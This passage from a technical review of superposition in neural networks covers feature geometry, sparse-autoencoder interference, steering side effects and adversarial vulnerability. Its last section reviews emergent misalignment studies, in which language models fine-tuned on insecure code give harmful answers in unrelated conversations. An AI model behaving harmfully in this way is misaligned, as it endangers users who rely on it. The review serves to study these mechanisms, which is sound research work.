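When each sample covered more text, a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. More words were then active at once, which normally makes superposition harder, but the correlations were also stronger, so fewer directions accounted for 95% of the variance.

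Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles with a second collection of web text and in a small transformer that they trained to report which words had appeared so far. These tasks all reward recovering the words in the input. A language model must instead predict the next token, so the benefit may differ. The researchers do not have a complete explanation of when one mechanism dominates, and they have not extended the analysis to untied readouts.

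### Why the months form a circle

Suppose that the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, which are the vectors that it only rescales, are then waves around the year. A sine wave and a cosine wave with the same number of cycles have the same eigenvalue, or scaling factor. If correlations fall off smoothly with distance, the waves with one cycle per year have the largest eigenvalue, apart from the constant vector that raises or lowers all months together. A network that keeps these two waves gives month number j the coordinates

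(cos 30j°, sin 30j°),

which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that this symmetry shapes the geometry of word-embedding models, and report that their predictions match large language models. When they removed every sentence containing two months, the geometry persisted at moderate embedding dimensions. They explain this by a hidden variable behind the statistics, which could be the season. If "snow" tends to occur with January and February, and "beach" with July and August, a model can still learn from these words which months are close.

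This result limits what constructive interference can explain. If two months never occur in the same sentence, neither can improve the other's readout, but their directions still reflect how they are related. The overlap between two features can therefore carry information about the data without helping to read out either one.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the calendar argument to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, transposing or inverting both chords in a pair has little effect on how often they occur together, and this symmetry accounts for the co-occurrence statistics with an R² of 0.82. The predicted geometry also appears in ChordBERT, a model trained on chord sequences.

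Circles and maps can also arise without any correlation between features. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add two numbers modulo 113, and another to classify the direction from one US city to another as one of eight compass directions. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so there were no correlations to exploit. Even so, the numbers formed circles, and a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not seen, with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the representation directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

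They call such coordinates value-coding features. The network stores them because it computes with them, and storing them does not require superposition. One can find out where a circle comes from by checking whether neighbours on it tend to occur together in the data.

### Overlaps that recur across training runs

If the data determine which features overlap, the same overlaps should appear every time a model is trained. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained their toy model of interference weights from two random seeds and got different overlaps, but the features in that model were independent, so nothing in the data favored one arrangement over another.

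*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) includes the missing comparison. For each setting, the researchers trained ten copies of a small model, computed the cosines between all pairs of class directions, and correlated these cosines across copies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the copies had the same pattern of overlaps:

| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated inputs | Inputs correlated in pairs | Inputs correlated globally |
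|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Correlations that link all the features therefore determine most of the arrangement, while correlations within separate pairs leave most of it to chance. A recurring overlap may still be useless to the model and recur only because that arrangement causes the least damage.

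### Incidental and structural interference

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental if the features are unrelated and share dimensions because they rarely occur together, as marine biology and abstract algebra might. It is structural if a relation between the features makes the arrangement natural, as with the days of the week. On this view, researchers should try to undo incidental sharing and preserve structural sharing.

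Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The two groups can be identified from the overlaps, which are -1/2 between any two features in the triangle, -1 between "heads" and "tails", and 0 between features in different groups. They are less obvious from a list of the five directions. With thousands of features in no particular order, such groups are hard to find by checking overlaps one pair at a time.

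Ivanov and colleagues therefore use the eigenspaces of the matrix W W^T. An eigenspace of a matrix is the set of all vectors that the matrix multiplies by a given factor. W W^T has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the overlap matrix W^T W but does not depend on the order of the features. In the example, W W^T multiplies every vector in the triangle's plane by 3/2 and every vector along the coin axis by 2. The eigenspaces show how many dimensions each group occupies, and the factors show how crowded those dimensions are, with three features in two dimensions for the triangle and two features in one dimension for the coin.

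The overlap matrix also has an eigenspace with eigenvalue 0. For features arranged in a triangle, this eigenspace contains the combination in which all the features have equal values and cancel out, which can't be detected from any single overlap.

A feature may spread over several eigenspaces. If it lies in only one, its capacity C_i is |w_i|² divided by the eigenvalue, which gives 2/3 for the triangle and 1/2 for the coin pair. Ivanov and colleagues prove that every feature lies in a single eigenspace if the capacities add up to m, the largest possible total. In 3,200 runs of the toy model with 1,024 features, the total was close to m, with small deviations when the features were very sparse. This has been verified only in toy models, so it may not hold for language models.

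An eigenspace can also combine unrelated groups of features. Two antipodal pairs on perpendicular axes don't interfere with each other, but W W^T multiplies vectors along both axes by 2, so both pairs lie in the same eigenspace.

More importantly, eigenspaces can't show whether interference is structural. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues formed the same triangles and antipodal pairs from independent features, which had no relations to represent. The 3,200 runs also used this model. Calling an overlap structural requires evidence about the data or about how the network uses the overlap, in addition to its shape.

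### Weighting overlap by use

Costa and Tolooshams include some of that evidence in their measure. For two SAE latents with decoder directions w_i and w_j of length one, they define effective interference as

(w_i · w_j) E[f_i f_j].

The effective interference between two latents is the product of their overlap, the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and the average product of their values on those inputs. Suppose two pairs of latents each have an overlap of 0.3. One pair is active together on 10% of inputs with an average product of 0.2, and the other on 0.1% of inputs with an average product of 20. Both have an effective interference of 0.006, so a frequent, weak interaction can have the same value as a rare, strong one. If two latents are never active together, the measure is zero whatever their overlap.

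The average squared length of the SAE's reconstruction equals the sum of the average squared lengths of the separate contributions, plus the effective interference of every ordered pair. Costa and Tolooshams call a positive interference term constructive, but they mean only that the two contributions lengthen the sum. Such a term may or may not improve a reading.

The measure also excludes false readings of inactive features. If the two features in the opening example never occurred together, their effective interference would be zero, even though the tied readout would give a value of 1/2 for the absent feature whenever the other was active. This omission makes sense for an SAE, whose latent values are what remains after its nonlinearity.

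An SAE's design determines how it can deal with these interactions. The four ways that we met earlier are orthogonal directions, a bias, a different encoder length and a different encoder direction. In the most constrained design, only orthogonality remains. For two active latents, a small training step then reduces the squared overlap by an amount proportional to

(w_i · w_j)² |f_i w_i - f_j w_j|².

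This pressure exists only on inputs where both latents are active, so it affects only the overlaps that cause interference. Consistent with this, in training runs on states of Pythia-160M, the squared overlap over all pairs increased while squared effective interference fell from its peak.

SAEs with separate encoder weights kept much more interaction. The positive and negative terms had a combined magnitude of about 40% to 50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and partly cancelled to leave about 15% to 25%. SAEs that other researchers had trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B generally had even more interaction. Overlap between active latents is substantial, but it doesn't follow that this overlap helps the language model or represents anything.

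### The dual-encoding claim

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, makes the stronger claim that a layer stores both which concepts are present and how they combine, and that overlaps between directions encode the combinations. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis".

Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then added a component that uses the latent values to predict what the SAE missed. Its linear part gives each latent an additional direction, and its nonlinear part uses products of latent values. The combined system's reconstruction error was 23% lower than that of the SAE alone. When Claflin trained all the parts together, the error was 41% lower than an ordinary SAE's.

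Most of this improvement does not involve combinations of features. When the component was trained after the SAE, its linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. If a latent contributes f_i w_i and the linear part adds f_i u_i, the sum is f_i (w_i + u_i), so each latent still has one direction, as in the additive model. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of these corrections.

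Joint training gives a similar result. Claflin replaced the model's states with reconstructions and measured how far its predictions moved. The linear part reduced this distance by 50.9%, the nonlinear part by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The products in the nonlinear part therefore add only one percentage point to the linear part's reduction. The added component has about half as many parameters as the SAE, so some improvement is unsurprising.

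The overlaps themselves provide a more direct test. If they encoded combinations, adding a separate component to encode those combinations should reduce the overlaps. But Claflin found that the overlaps in the joint system were similar to those in the ordinary SAE. The lengths of the latents' weight vectors did change, splitting into a short and a longer group, and the short vectors contributed relatively more to the added component.

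Claflin also changed the value of a single feature extracted from the nonlinear part and measured the effect on formal or casual words that were either emotional or neutral. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). But Claflin picked this feature out of 7,500 because it responded strongly to the same kinds of text, so the p-value is weak evidence. Later layers are also nonlinear, so two changes can combine non-additively even if the edited layer stores features additively. Changing the linear part produced no such interaction, which somewhat supports Claflin's interpretation.

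The strongest examples of these features in text were mostly words like "that" and punctuation marks, so it is unclear what the features represent. A simpler way to store a combination such as "pleasant surprise" is for an earlier layer to compute it and write it along its own direction, as with the AND outputs described earlier. The results suggest that this SAE missed useful information, but they give little reason to think that the overlaps encode it.

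### What superposition leaves unexplained

Related features lie close together in a model's state space, and the days of the week appear in order. The superposition hypothesis does not by itself predict this. It explains why feature directions overlap, but it requires only that they be nearly orthogonal, to limit interference. Swapping the directions of "Monday" and "chemistry", for example, would leave the set of overlaps unchanged. Because the actual arrangement reflects relations between features, assigning the same features random directions would not reproduce the model's state space.

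The statistics of the data are the main explanation for which features become neighbours. Prieto and colleagues show why a network with limited space benefits from placing correlated features near each other, and Karkada and colleagues derive the order of the months from how words occur together. Value-coding features explain the cases without correlations. The eigenspaces of Ivanov and colleagues describe an arrangement once it exists, and effective interference measures how much of it is in use, but neither predicts which features will be neighbours.

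Deriving the geometry of features from a full table of their correlations is a real explanation because the table describes the data, even though it nearly determines the geometry and so might seem to assume too much. The symmetry argument assumes even less, only that the statistics depend on the distance between months.

It is less clear how much of a language model's geometry these accounts cover. The study that found the circles of days and months also examined about 2,000 clusters of SAE latents in the language model Mistral-7B, and only the clusters for days and months seemed clearly interesting. This does not show that such structure is rare, because the study used two-dimensional plots, which could easily hide more complicated shapes. The best evidence therefore comes from a few concepts with an obvious order.

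### Whether SAE directions can settle the matter

Much of the evidence about geometry in language models consists of SAE decoder directions, and SAE training affects how these overlap. Costa and Tolooshams found that SAEs of different designs had quite different patterns of interference, even when trained on the same states. Reconstruction quality hardly helps to choose between them. An SAE with tied weights and a bias left 8.6% of the variance unexplained, while one with untied weights left 8.3% but had the most positive interference.

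Retraining the same SAE design with a different random seed also changes the directions. Costa and Tolooshams matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in another. The average cosine between matches ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 across four types of SAE, and only 3% to 25% of directions had a match with a cosine above 0.9. The overall level of interference was stable across seeds, so one SAE may give a fair idea of how much latents overlap in SAEs of its type, but it is a much less reliable guide to the overlap between two particular latents.

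Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE with too few active latents mixes the directions of correlated features, even if the true directions are orthogonal. Related latents can therefore cluster either because the model places related features close together or because the SAE has blended them. Either could explain a finding that decoder directions overlap more for concepts that often occur together.

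Cases with known features are more informative. Prieto and colleagues propose their word dataset as a test for SAEs, because one can compare the learned directions and their overlaps with the true ones. Another option is to use token embeddings, which are the model's own weights, one vector per token, so no SAE can have distorted them. But they cover only the tokens themselves, not what the model computes in later layers.

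## What changing one feature does to the others

To find out what a feature does, researchers often change it and watch the network's output. They either steer the network, by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its state as it runs, or subtract the feature's contribution from that state. When features overlap, either change also changes the readings of other features.

### The side effect of a push

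If we add α w_i to the state h, the reading of feature j becomes

v_j · (h + α w_i) = v_j · h + α (v_j · w_i).

Adding α w_i to the activation changes the reading of feature j by α (v_j · w_i), whatever else is active. Raising the value of feature i by α would cause the same change through interference. With the three directions at 120 degrees and tied readouts, adding w_1 raises the reading of feature 1 by 1 and lowers the other two by 1/2. If only feature 2 was active, with value 1, the readings of features 1 and 2 are now both 1/2.

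No vector can change only feature 1's reading here. The three readout vectors add up to zero, so the changes in the three readings must also add up to zero. Raising feature 1's reading by 1 therefore lowers the other two by a total of 1. Adding w_1 lowers each by 1/2, while adding (1, 1/√3) leaves feature 2's reading unchanged and lowers feature 3's by 1. In general, a vector that changes only the reading of feature i exists exactly when v_i is not a linear combination of the other readout vectors.

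Side effects can also come from steering with the wrong vector, and they look the same in the output as those caused by overlap between feature directions. For example, if a researcher steers with a difference of means equal to w_1 + 0.5 w_2, the reading of feature 2 rises half as much as that of feature 1, even if the two directions are orthogonal.

Subtracting f_i w_i removes feature i and its interference with the readings of other features. Those readings improve if the interference was harmful and worsen if it was helpful. In the Wikipedia network of Prieto and colleagues, for example, deleting "December" would lower the reading of "Christmas".

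### Why large pushes get past thresholds

A threshold only removes interference up to a certain size. In the earlier example of features A and B with an overlap of 0.2, a bias of -0.2 removes the false reading of A when B has value 1. If we raise B to 5, the interference grows to 1, so A reads as 1 - 0.2 = 0.8 and appears to be present.

When there are many features, the number of false readings grows quickly with the size of the push. In the earlier example of a million features in 4,096 dimensions, 64 active features cause about 32 false readings at a threshold of 0.5. A push of size 8 along one direction adds as much interference variance as another 64 active features and raises the number of false readings to about 2,300. A push of size 16 raises it to about 37,000.

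A push along one feature's direction also lengthens the state, as extra active features do, so normalisation shrinks all the other features' readings, even when their directions don't overlap with the pushed one. For example, if 64 features are active with value 1 along orthogonal directions, a push of 8 along another orthogonal direction lowers their readings by 29%.

Changing one feature by a large amount can reveal connections to other features that have no effect at ordinary values. Steering experiments often need changes this large to get a visible result, so their results may partly reflect those connections.

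### Steering with unrelated features

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether pushing along one feature affects another with an unrelated meaning. They used public SAEs with 32,768 latents for two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They measured "interference" as the cosine between two decoder directions, which we call overlap. To compare meanings, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short description of each latent, converted the descriptions into vectors with another model, and took the cosine between the vectors.

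They grouped latents with similar descriptions and randomly chose 180 targets from Pythia-70M and 480 from GPT-2 Small. They paired each target with latents from other groups, in five ranges of overlap from 0–0.1 to 0.4–1. They repeated this with four cutoffs for similarity of meaning, from 0.4 down to 0.15, to check that the results did not depend on how they defined "unrelated". Large overlaps are uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of pairs had an overlap below 0.1.

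The test for each target used sentences that stop just before one of the target's typical tokens. It added the unrelated latent's direction to the model's state and measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards the target's tokens. For example, adding the direction of a latent for certain surnames made Pythia-70M more likely to continue "In the next week, we will go to" with "Berlin" or "London".

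The effect grew with overlap in both models, and regressions that controlled for similarity of meaning gave the same result. In a separate check on one layer of Pythia-70M, high-overlap latents changed the predictions far more than randomly chosen ones. These results match the side-effect formula and are decent evidence that overlap between decoder directions affects the output.

The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret, however, because Gong and colleagues tried strengths from -20 to 20 and kept the best result for each sentence. Even a useless direction will move the predictions the right way at some strength, so the comparison with random latents is more informative than the effect itself. Because they allowed negative strengths, the experiment also does not test whether the sign of the overlap predicts the direction of the change.

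The effect in GPT-2 Small was about a hundred times weaker than in Pythia-70M, or about ten times weaker once the researchers left out targets that barely responded to their own direction. In a smaller test, the effect in Gemma-2-2B fell between the two. Gemma-2-2B is deeper than both other models, so depth alone does not explain the difference. When the researchers instead measured the total probability of the target's own tokens, all three models showed similar effects.

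Another of their experiments fits the formula less well. They replaced the decoder directions with vectors computed from gradients for the tokens that activate each latent most. These vectors were about ten times as effective, but their effect hardly depended on overlap with the target, and the target's own vector worked less well than those of unrelated latents. If overlap were responsible, the target's own vector should have worked best, so most of this larger effect must come from something other than the overlap they measured.

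They also scaled single neurons up and down. Some neurons had strong connections to more than 500 groups of latents. Amplifying these neurons changed the predictions a lot, but switching them off changed the predictions less than switching off neurons with fewer connections did. This asymmetry would make sense if the network tolerates ordinary interference but not far larger amounts, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

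### Transfer between models

Gong and colleagues then asked whether the overlaps they found in the two small models predict anything about larger ones. They collected words that activate latents overlapping with, say, location latents in the small models, and placed such words before test sentences. The score is how often words of the target type entered the model's 30 most likely predictions. Here are three of the eight word types, with the score for high-overlap words first and for random words second:

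| Word type | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20.8% / 18.2% | 12.7% / 10.7% | 28.2% / 24.5% |
| Science | 20.1% / 17.9% | 20.4% / 20.2% | 48.2% / 42.2% |
| Colours | 22.0% / 21.0% | 13.6% / 15.7% | 19.1% / 18.4% |

Across all eight types and three larger models, high-overlap words did significantly better than random ones in 15 of 24 comparisons, by 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Some effect therefore seems to transfer, but it is small. It is doubtful that overlap explains it, because the overlaps in a small model do not reliably predict even that model's own behaviour in this test. In 7 of the 16 comparisons on the small models, high-overlap words did worse than random ones.

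Steering the larger models with gradient vectors looked more successful. With tuned strengths, target words entered the top ten predictions more than 95% of the time for locations, names and emotions, but the tuning makes this figure hard to compare with other results. The vectors also affected general ability. At a quarter of their original strength, 149 of 174 location vectors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark.

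On their conference poster, Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition "is NOT random". The shared pairs support this in one sense, because we would not expect the same unrelated-looking pairs in two separately trained models if only the random starting weights determined which features overlap. But recurrence alone does not establish the routing interpretation, since similar training data could also produce shared overlaps. In the toy classifiers described earlier, correlated inputs were enough to give separately trained copies nearly the same overlaps.

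The pairs themselves point to shared data. Gong and colleagues used two language models to assess 459,229 pairs with high overlap but low similarity in meaning. In 27.7% of them, at least one model found a plausible relation. One such pair links playing cards with economic studies, apparently because "Card" is also an economist's name. Another links the letters "acher" with researchers on the minimum wage, one of whom is named Wascher. Any model trained on English text with similar tokens could learn these links, whether or not they improve its performance.

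In a stricter test, a judge compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair that was equally similar in meaning, and chose the high-overlap pair as more closely related 64.3% of the time. Some of the "unrelated" pairs are therefore related in ways that the descriptions miss. For others, a relation is easy to invent afterwards. Both judges saw no relation between "Beethoven" and expressions of frustration, but the researchers suggest that his deafness may connect them.

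An experiment would favour routing only if it showed that removing a shared overlap makes the network worse. Steering with large pushes cannot show this, so the results are better evidence for shared training data, or for similarities in how SAEs divide up states, than for routing.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would barely notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. Superposition may be one cause, because small changes to many different features can add up in the reading of a single feature.

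To see how much, suppose that someone may change all the feature values at once, as long as the list of changes has length at most ε. With a tied readout, the reading of feature i can then move by at most

ε √(Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²).

For directions of length one, this limit equals ε/√C_i, where C_i is the capacity defined earlier. Without superposition, C_i is 1 and the reading moves by at most ε. If 100 features share 20 dimensions equally, C_i is 1/5 and the limit is 2.2 ε. A random change of the same length typically moves the reading by only a tenth of that, because most of the interference cancels. So a network can handle ordinary noise and still be vulnerable to carefully chosen changes.

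Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 and found that their toy model became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. Its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. This fits the calculation, since the square of the limit is ε²/C_i, and 1/C_i is the number of features per dimension when all features share equally. The researchers were hesitant to say how much superposition explains the vulnerability of real networks.

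In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main explanation for adversarial examples. They trained 30 toy models with 100 features in 20 dimensions, at different levels of sparsity, and allowed changes to each input of up to 10% of the average input length. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. They do not explain the dip.

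They also trained the models on a mixture of normal and adversarial inputs, which made the models less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair of models they compared closely, the average overlap was about half as large in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training too, but needed very large changes to eliminate superposition entirely. Robust models were often less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

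Evidence from a real network comes from Gorton and Lewis, who compared ordinary and robust versions of ResNet18, an image classifier. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with the same number of active latents reconstructed the robust versions' states better. Under the stronger of two attacks, adversarial images activated an average of 351 latents in the last layer, compared with 126 for clean images. Under the weaker attack, the number barely rose.

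Gorton and Lewis took the better reconstruction as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation. But an SAE would also reconstruct the robust network's states better if the network represented fewer features, or if its states varied along fewer directions, whether or not the features overlapped. The result is therefore only weak evidence about superposition. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in ResNet18 directly, so they could not test whether it makes the network vulnerable.

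### Predicting which changes succeed

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a revised version of the 2025 study behind those toy classifiers. If interference causes the vulnerability, the overlaps should determine which changes succeed. Their toy inputs contain evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so the researchers can recompute it after any change and check that it is still the same.

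When a linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes, the most effective change alters each piece of evidence in proportion to how closely its class direction aligns with the difference between two class directions. Changes found by a standard search had a cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random changes.

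When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the researchers kept one class direction orthogonal to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class. These controls make a strong case that interference causes the vulnerability in this toy model.

The toy model may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Attacks transferred between separately trained copies of the model 5% of the time with uncorrelated inputs, 33% with inputs correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations linked all the classes and gave the copies nearly the same overlaps. Similar data are enough to produce transfer, even though nothing in this task requires the network to route activity between classes. This weakens the case that Gong and colleagues' results are evidence of routing.

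Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final class scores. They compared the changes an attack caused in the scores of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from the overlaps. With 10 classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Stronger weight decay, which makes a wide layer use fewer dimensions, also raised the correlation.

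Part of this pattern follows from the geometry. In a plane, a change that raises one class score relative to another can go in only a few directions, so its effects on other classes are easy to predict. The correlation describes the structure of successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. Attacks still succeeded in the network with 10 dimensions, where overlaps explained little of their structure. Superposition among the class directions therefore can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient but not necessary.

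### What robust training gives up

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes an explanation for the reduction that Gorton and Lewis found. On this account, adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which are useful on clean inputs but easy to disrupt with small changes, and this leaves fewer features to store and so less superposition.

To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features in the same toy model by 6 and the other 70, which counted as non-robust, by 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels. Models with ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest sparsity levels.

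The set-up nearly guarantees this perfect match. The permitted change was 10% of the average input length, an estimated 0.9 to 1.4, while a weak feature's value never exceeds 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any weak feature completely, so the network gains very little by storing one.

In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 features had the same distribution, so none was more fragile than another. Adversarial training still made the models drop more features than ordinary training did, which suggests that non-robust features are only part of the explanation. In this experiment, the harm that interference does under attack seems to be enough to explain the result. Only the experiment with weak features supports Elimadi's account of which features are dropped.

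### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Stevinson and colleagues review several explanations of adversarial examples that do not need superposition, including one based on linearity. Suppose a classifier has a single linear readout of 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or -0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 1, although no pixel changes much and there is only one feature.

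Another explanation is that the data contain patterns that predict the right answer but people do not notice. A network that relies on these patterns will change its answer when they change. Networks trained only on adversarial images with the corresponding wrong labels do well on normal images, which supports this explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial images contain interfering combinations of useful features, but their experiments do not test this against the other explanation. Other explanations focus on the shape of the boundaries between classes or general properties of high-dimensional spaces.

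These explanations are compatible. Non-robust patterns might be stored in superposition, as Elimadi supposes, and the resulting overlaps might affect where the boundaries lie. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so the main cause could differ between networks. Nobody has yet measured how much of a large network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

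### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can also change features that it did not target. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a language model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, attribute this to overlap. If fine-tuning pushes the state along a direction for insecure code, the change in another feature is about

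Δf_j ≈ α (w_j · w_insecure).

This is the side-effect formula with a tied readout. On this account, harmful features become stronger because their directions lie close to the direction for insecure code.

Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on secure or insecure code and counted harmful answers to a set of general questions. With SAEs, they selected the 100 latents most correlated with each kind of code, and the 100 most correlated with toxic text. They then measured how close the code latents were to the toxic ones, using the highest cosines between the groups:

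| Model | Secure–toxic cosine | Insecure–toxic cosine | Harmful answers after secure code | Harmful answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

The insecure-code latents were closer to the toxic ones in every model, and so were the latents for incorrect health, career and legal advice. Within the Gemma models, a higher cosine also went with more harmful answers, but this comparison covers only three models. Llama had the highest cosine but gave fewer harmful answers than three of the other models. Secure code led to 56 harmful answers in Gemma-2-2B and none in Gemma-2-27B, although the cosines were almost equal. Overlap is therefore at best one of several influences on how much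 harmful behaviour appears.

As Gemma-2-2B was fine-tuned on insecure code, its states moved towards both the insecure-code latents and the toxic latents, and its harmful answers became more common. This is consistent with overlap, but a simpler explanation that doesn't require interference is that insecure code and toxic text share an active feature, such as an intention to cause harm, and fine-tuning strengthens that feature directly. Any latents that appeared in both groups of 100 would also raise the measured cosine.

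The derivation also assumes that the encoder and decoder vectors are equal, but Costa and Tolooshams found that an encoder with its own weights can filter out much of the effect of overlap between decoder directions. It leaves out thresholds as well. A toxic feature that has a cosine of 0.2 with the changed feature receives a fifth of the push, which a threshold in the network could suppress if the push is small.

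Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code examples and removed the half whose latents were closest to toxic latents. Fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on the rest gave 57 harmful answers, compared with 87 for the full mixture and 84 after removing half at random. A filter based on a language model's judgement did about as well, with 59. The geometric filter left the model about as good at predicting insecure code as random removal did, which suggests that the filter did more than remove insecure examples. However, this filter would work under any explanation in which examples that resemble toxic text cause the harm.

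Minegishi and colleagues found that the latents for harmful fine-tuning data lie closer to toxic latents, and that removing the closest data reduces harmful answers. The claim that overlap causes the harm is an inference. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that they have not changed the distance between features to see whether the behaviour changes. Their suggestion that insecure code and toxic language lie close together because they occur together in online forums is also untested.
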